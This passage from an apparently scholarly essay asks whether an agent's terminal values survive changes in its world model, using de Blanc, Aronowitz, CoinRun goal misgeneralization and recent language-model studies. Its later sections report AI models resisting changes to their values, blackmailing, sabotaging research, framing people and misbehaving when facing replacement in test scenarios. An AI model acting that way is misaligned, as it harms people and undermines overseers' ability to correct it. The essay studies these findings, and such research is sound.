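He could value both at 1, or fires at 2 and chilies at 0, or the reverse. All three fit his old value equally well, but he would live very differently under each. London and Mohseni discuss Steele and Stefánsson's principle that a rational agent shouldn't *expect* new distinctions to change its preferences. This wouldn't help him choose, because he could satisfy the principle beforehand and still end up with any of the three.

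Ngo worries that many human values will hold up poorly as people understand the world better. Someone who disapproves of betting may find it hard to keep disapproving once they realize that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet. A reader replied that buying groceries is still quite different from betting. The reader who described the boy and the cake thinks that real values always survive a change of world model. If a believer seems to lose one, in his view, either she wanted it as a means or she really wanted something else that went with it, such as a sense of purpose. He even suggests defining values as whatever survives such a change, which would make his claim true by definition, like Tyler's claim that an animal's values never change. At the opposite extreme, another reader said that the believer's old self has died and a different agent has taken over her body.

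Neither view fits every case. The man who learns what heat is keeps his old value, since his preferences among the things he could already distinguish stay the same. When he decides that chilies don't count, he adds something his old value didn't contain. The woman who now cares for the sick for their own sake has a new terminal value if she used to do it only because God wanted it.

When several translations fit equally well, chance can decide between them in de Blanc's program. Suppose the old model has two kinds of particle that behave exactly alike, and the machine wants only the first kind. The new model has two kinds of wave that also behave exactly alike. The machine can match the particles with the waves in two ways, both of which fit perfectly, and it will probably end up with whichever is closer to its random starting point. Its present utility function can't settle the choice,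 because it doesn't score waves. A person making such a choice might be swayed by an argument, a feeling or friends.

In each case, a cognitive process takes in an old value and two world models and outputs a terminal value, something the agent wants for its own sake. The origin reading is therefore false of these agents. The derivation reading is still true, because the machine doesn't want waves as a means to getting particles.

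The revision reading is harder to assess. The discovery gives the agent grounds for replacing its utility function, but it isn't evidence that the old goal was bad. A defender can also appeal to de Blanc's suggestion that programmers translate the goal into every possible model before they turn the machine on. The machine would then have a complete utility function from the start, and later discoveries would only determine which part it uses. This works if the designers can specify all the models in advance. But people aren't born with a rule for translating their values, and those who come to see the world differently, as Totschnig describes, may have to work one out as they go.

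### Meat or dairy?

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values and world models overlap, whereas the discussion above treats the two as separate, even though the values refer to the model. For example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist who sees no point in keeping meat and dairy apart. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and still thinks of days as beginning at sunset. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her old way of life, because the way a person divides up the possibilities is part of how she values them. Most people would instead say that Masha has secular values and some leftover habits of thought.

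The alternative is that the divisions only reflect values that exist elsewhere in the mind. This is true of some machines. The designer of a robot that walks through hedge mazes can fix its goal first and then work out which simplified map of the maze is most useful relative to the resources it uses. A robot that trims the hedges would need a different map, showing how tall they are, because its goal is different.

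People's divisions also have other sources, including their language. In an experiment Aronowitz describes, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Masha's divisions come from values she has given up, but they still affect what she eats. If she had asked herself "spicy or mild?", she might have chosen a different lunch.

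Aronowitz also describes Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. He shops for windows by comparing single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. He would usually be described as caring about birds but planning badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly overlooks distinctions like this, he is ambivalent about birds. Zaid, by contrast, doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, because it is better for his values to fit together. If so, learning to describe the world differently can give someone a reason to change what they want, contrary to the revision reading.

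The weakness of this argument is that a division doesn't show which outcome a person wants. A man who wanted to kill birds would also sort windows by their coatings. Aronowitz accepts that the same division can suit several goals, and that Zaid could restore coherence by dropping his brother's categories instead. If Masha would happily eat a cheeseburger, she doesn't want to keep meat and dairy apart for its own sake, whatever question she asks first.

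But her question does affect her choices, which it wouldn't if she were an ideal agent. In Jeffrey's theory, an option is equally desirable however the agent divides up the possibilities. Aronowitz limits the argument to agents like us, who can't consider every possibility and have to pick a few questions to ask. For such agents, a new world model can matter before it changes any value. A farmer who begins to sort animals by whether they feel pain instead of by price may want exactly what he wanted before, but he will face new questions about his pigs.

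## Language models whose values come from training

The farmer may have learned to sort animals by whether they feel pain, and come to care about pigs, through two different processes. In a language model, a single process produces both the things that resemble beliefs and the things that resemble values.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across many documents, and a separate program adjusts the weights to make the correct words more probable. The developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights further on a smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations. They also score the model's own answers and use the scores as a reward.

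A language model may say that penicillin doesn't cure viral infections and advise a doctor to tell her patient the truth. Training produces both answers by adjusting the same numbers in the model. Developers don't write a list of facts into one part of the program and a utility function into another. They can also use the same technique to teach facts and values. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that training on specially written documents sometimes gives a model genuine beliefs, and its researchers use similar documents to teach values.

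It's debatable whether training is a cognitive process of the model. Training takes in text and the model's guesses, and produces a model that answers differently. But a separate program makes the adjustments, and the company decides when to run it, which makes training look more like surgery than thinking. On the other hand, a dog doesn't deliberately adjust the connections in its brain, and we still say that it learns.

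The anonymous commenter's contrast between beliefs and terminal values is hard to maintain for language models, whether or not training is a cognitive process. If it is, the origin reading is false of any terminal values that training gives a model. If it isn't, the origin reading may be true of those values, but most of the model's beliefs don't come from a cognitive process either. The exceptions are beliefs the model picks up while reading, such as the result in a laboratory report, which it can then state without any change to its weights. It therefore matters whether an argument in a conversation can change a model's values too.

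### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment with a much simpler system showed that training can produce a goal nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and looks for a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

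When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. It had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, and going to the end was apparently easier to learn.

More varied experience made the mistake far less common, even when the coin was in a random place in only 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had found coins only in the last fifth of each level went on to find them anywhere. These agents learned a better goal from the start, but the one in *CoinRun* (2023) continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, and it learned to go for the coin without receiving any reward information there. If such learning is cognitive, that counts against the origin reading. It doesn't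 refute the revision reading, because the new levels gave evidence that the two goals were different but no evidence that coins were more worth wanting.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games bears on the derivation reading. The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they disliked, the agent pursued a means beyond the point where it was useful. The agent wasn't learning during the test, so its tendency to collect spare keys couldn't fade. This makes it hard to say whether keys had become an end or still had an out-of-date instrumental value.

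### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences were coherent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders because the answers varied.

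They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. To allow for the variation, they treated an outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi(z), \quad \text{with } z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at 0 and rises toward 1. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and ten dollars has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 0.8, so the model should choose the kayak about 79% of the time.

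Such utilities more accurately predicted the choices of larger models that Mazeika and colleagues had held back for testing. Circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to a kayak, appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and their utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average.

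None of this separates means from ends, so Mazeika and colleagues added a test for instrumental values. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. Suppose a company either finds an investor or doesn't, and then either succeeds or fails. If the chance of success is 70% with the investor and 20% without, and the model values success at 1 and failure at 0, it should value the two starting states as follows:

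$$V(\text{investor}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7 \qquad V(\text{no investor}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

The models' utilities matched this pattern more closely as model size increased. The match disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

This is some evidence that large models value certain things for what they lead to, which is the distinction the derivation reading relies on. But a model could also have learned separately that investors are good and that success is better. A stricter test, like the one Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, would check whether the model still prefers to have the investor after learning that this investor's money would not help the company. The final states also aren't necessarily terminal values, because they are just where the scenario ends, like the positions where a chess program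 stops searching.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Nobody had deliberately trained it to value lives this way. The larger the models were, the more similar their utilities were to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training text overlaps. If they are right, the models learned these preferences along with their knowledge of the world.

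Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences would be reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the preference was stronger. This fits the theoretical argument that agents have reason to keep their goals, but a low rating on a questionnaire doesn't show that a model would resist the change. In other experiments, some models have acted to prevent training from changing their values.

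### Retraining toward a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's values. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to represent the population, and gave the simulated citizens profiles drawn from the US census. They recorded how often the citizens chose each outcome, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to match those frequencies. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

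It's less clear how much this changed the model's behavior. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models they tested chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The Llama model did so 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between fitted utilities and behavior.

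Even so, if training is a cognitive process, the origin reading is false of any values the retraining produced. But the experiment doesn't support the view that models can have grounds for revising their values, because the training examples contained only the assembly's choices, not its reasons. The same procedure could have taught the model to make miserly choices.

### One ranking or several?

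A single ranking may predict most of a model's choices without producing them. Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the horse 80% of the time, and the horse over ten dollars 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and every choice is subject to the same kind of random noise, it should choose the kayak over ten dollars at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested broke this rule too often for any single ranking with such noise to explain. The violations remained when the question's wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

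This is compatible with the 94.4% figure, because a ranking that correctly predicts 94 out of 100 choices still gets six wrong, and those six may follow a different ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues' method can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model answers "A" every time. Each outcome appears first in half of the questions, so the model seems to choose the kayak half the time and ten dollars half the time. The fitted utilities would imply that the model is indifferent between them, even though its answers didn't depend on either outcome.

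Surveys of models' values have a similar problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests whether the cultural values that such surveys find belong to the model or result from the survey's design, and concludes that the method has significant limitations. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues) tries six ways of changing how eight models rank values, including direct instructions, persuasion and role-play. It concludes that the rankings aren't stable.

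People's preferences also depend on wording, as the medical treatment experiment showed, and we don't conclude from this that people have no values. But these results make it risky to infer a terminal value from a ranking. They also complicate any test of the revision reading, since an answer might change because the question was worded differently, not because the model's values changed.

### Insecure code and bad advice

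Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could become broadly misaligned. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the change appeared in their answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training hadn't simply removed their restraint. Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

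A possible explanation is that the training changed which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters from the text they first train on, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A character who gives people dangerous medical advice is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such advice may strengthen a malicious character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that internal features related to such characters became more active after training on bad advice and helped cause the bad behavior.

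*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the original model matters. The model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

If this explanation is right, a model's world model can include how malicious people talk long before the model talks that way itself. Fine-tuning can then make the model act on malicious values it could already describe, without having to create them from nothing. This weakens the origin reading, because something the model learned about people helps explain what it comes to pursue. But a thousand examples of insecure code are no reason to want people harmed, so the change was not the kind of revision that the revision reading rules out.

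The views a model ends up supporting depend on the training method as well as the examples. *Value Drifts* (2025) compares three methods of training a model on preferences between answers. One test trained Qwen3-4B on preferences for answers that took an opposing stance on climate change. PPO raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.42 and DPO raised it by 0.11, while SimPO lowered it by 0.03.

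The result also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful examples. When 75% of the examples were harmful, the model's score on self-interest moved 21 percentage points if it answered immediately, but only 5 points if it first wrote 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. When all the examples were harmful, the same amount of reasoning reduced a 40-point shift by only about half.

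Reasoning pushed every model's score toward the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. The model's bad values may still have been there, so its higher score doesn't show that reasoning restored its better values.

### Examples with reasons

The same examples of behavior can teach a model different values, depending on how earlier training explained that behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents explaining these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents explaining them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions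 on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese examples fit both values, just as the CoinRun rewards fit both goals, and the documents determined which value a model learned. So models trained on the same examples can learn different values if they have read different documents.

Anthropic relies on explanations when it trains Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company wants Claude to have good values "in the same way that a person can have good personal values" while being very good at a job. Anthropic also wants the document to help Claude understand why the company shapes it as it does. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution moves from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute bans, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to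 write training examples and rank answers.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested in *Teaching Claude Why* whether explanations carry over to new situations better than examples do. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training cases also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

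They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. This is stronger evidence that the model had learned something general, because the assistant in these conversations was never itself tempted to misbehave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted when the researchers then trained models with rewards.

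Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two other models, using situations in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced:

| Rate of misbehavior | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| After examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With enough examples, though, written reasoning alone did about as well as the combination on Qwen3-32B.

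They also compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. All the models learned the same five rules, but some also learned the values behind them, and others learned many subrules that were about as long in total as the explanations. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting their rules to excuse harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

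So explanations seem to generalize better than examples alone, at least in these tests. The advantage over detailed rules is smaller. Most of the evidence comes from a company that already favored explanations, and Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why their methods work.

The cheese experiment suggests that these models were not persuaded by good reasons, which is consistent with the revision reading. Li and colleagues' method taught a concern for affordability and a liking for American things equally readily, without offering evidence that either was worth having. The explanations described what each model's examples had in common. To show that a model responds to reasons as reasons, researchers would have to give it good and bad explanations for the same conduct and find that it accepted only the good ones.

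A model may also learn what Claude values without coming to value it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. These models partly resemble the anthropologist who understands a code of honor without wanting to live by it.

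### Arguing with a model

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, but the model takes the whole conversation so far as input each time it answers, so an argument can affect what it says next. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests, had another model argue with them for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Both models also changed their choices of action in about 40% of cases.

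These figures call for some caution. A model that answered two-option questions at random would change about half of its answers. Geng and colleagues also chose risky requests on which the two models had disagreed, and the models' positions on those requests may have been weaker than usual.

They also compared ways of persuading. If the models were weighing reasons, information should work much better than a mention of what prominent people think:

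| Stated positions changed by | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Appeals to empathy | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| Views of prominent people | 64.4% | 15.1% |

For GPT-5, the difference was small. Claude was more selective, though appeals to empathy moved it slightly more often than information did. These results are weak evidence against the revision reading, because much of the movement looks like yielding to pressure. People's opinions may be harder to change. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics with a model or read its statements. Their opinions hardly changed, while the model's stated positions shifted substantially.

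In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models debated who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. Some models that changed their verdict also began to appeal to values that only their opponent had raised before. They may have adopted those values, or they may just have been repeating the argument that won.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much more stability. Models played people with assigned values through a series of simulated conversations, and only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted by the stricter of two measures. But staying in character is different from defending a position against someone trying to change it. Models also had trouble playing people with moderate values, and many of these characters moved toward more traditional values.

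Geng and colleagues compared a model's answers with the conversation in its context to its answers without it. The shift in answers needs no change to the model's weights, according to an article on the study (AIhub, 2026). So if someone deletes the conversation, the same model will answer as it did before, apart from its usual variation. The shift can last longer only if the text does, for example because a memory feature carries it into later conversations.

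The man who came to care about foreigners after talking to his friend would still care the next morning, but a language model that comes to the same view in one conversation starts the next with its original view. If the model acquires a terminal value at all, it keeps that value only while the argument is in its context.

### Models that help to train themselves

Training changes a model lastingly, but it seems to be something done to the model. A model reads an argument itself, but the reading leaves no lasting change. Some recent methods combine the two.

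*Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model state the general rules by which it responds to risky requests, then compares them with the model's behavior. Training can remove a mismatch by changing either the rules or the behavior. Both methods worked, and changing the behavior didn't make models refuse more harmless requests. A person who finds that she doesn't live by her principles has the same two options, but she has to decide for herself whether the principle or the conduct is at fault, whereas here the researchers decide.

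Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a larger role in producing the training data. For conversations about users' dilemmas, Claude wrote an answer, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit better. The rewritten answers then became training examples for the same kind of model. The misbehavior rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

Here it's much harder to deny that a cognitive process helped produce the model's later values, because interpreting a principle and noticing that an answer falls short of it are as cognitive as anything a language model does. Claude didn't adjust its own weights in the last step, but Kate didn't rewire her own brain either when years of surgery made her devoted to it. The larger difference is that Kate chose to become a surgeon, whereas Anthropic chose Claude's constitution and training.
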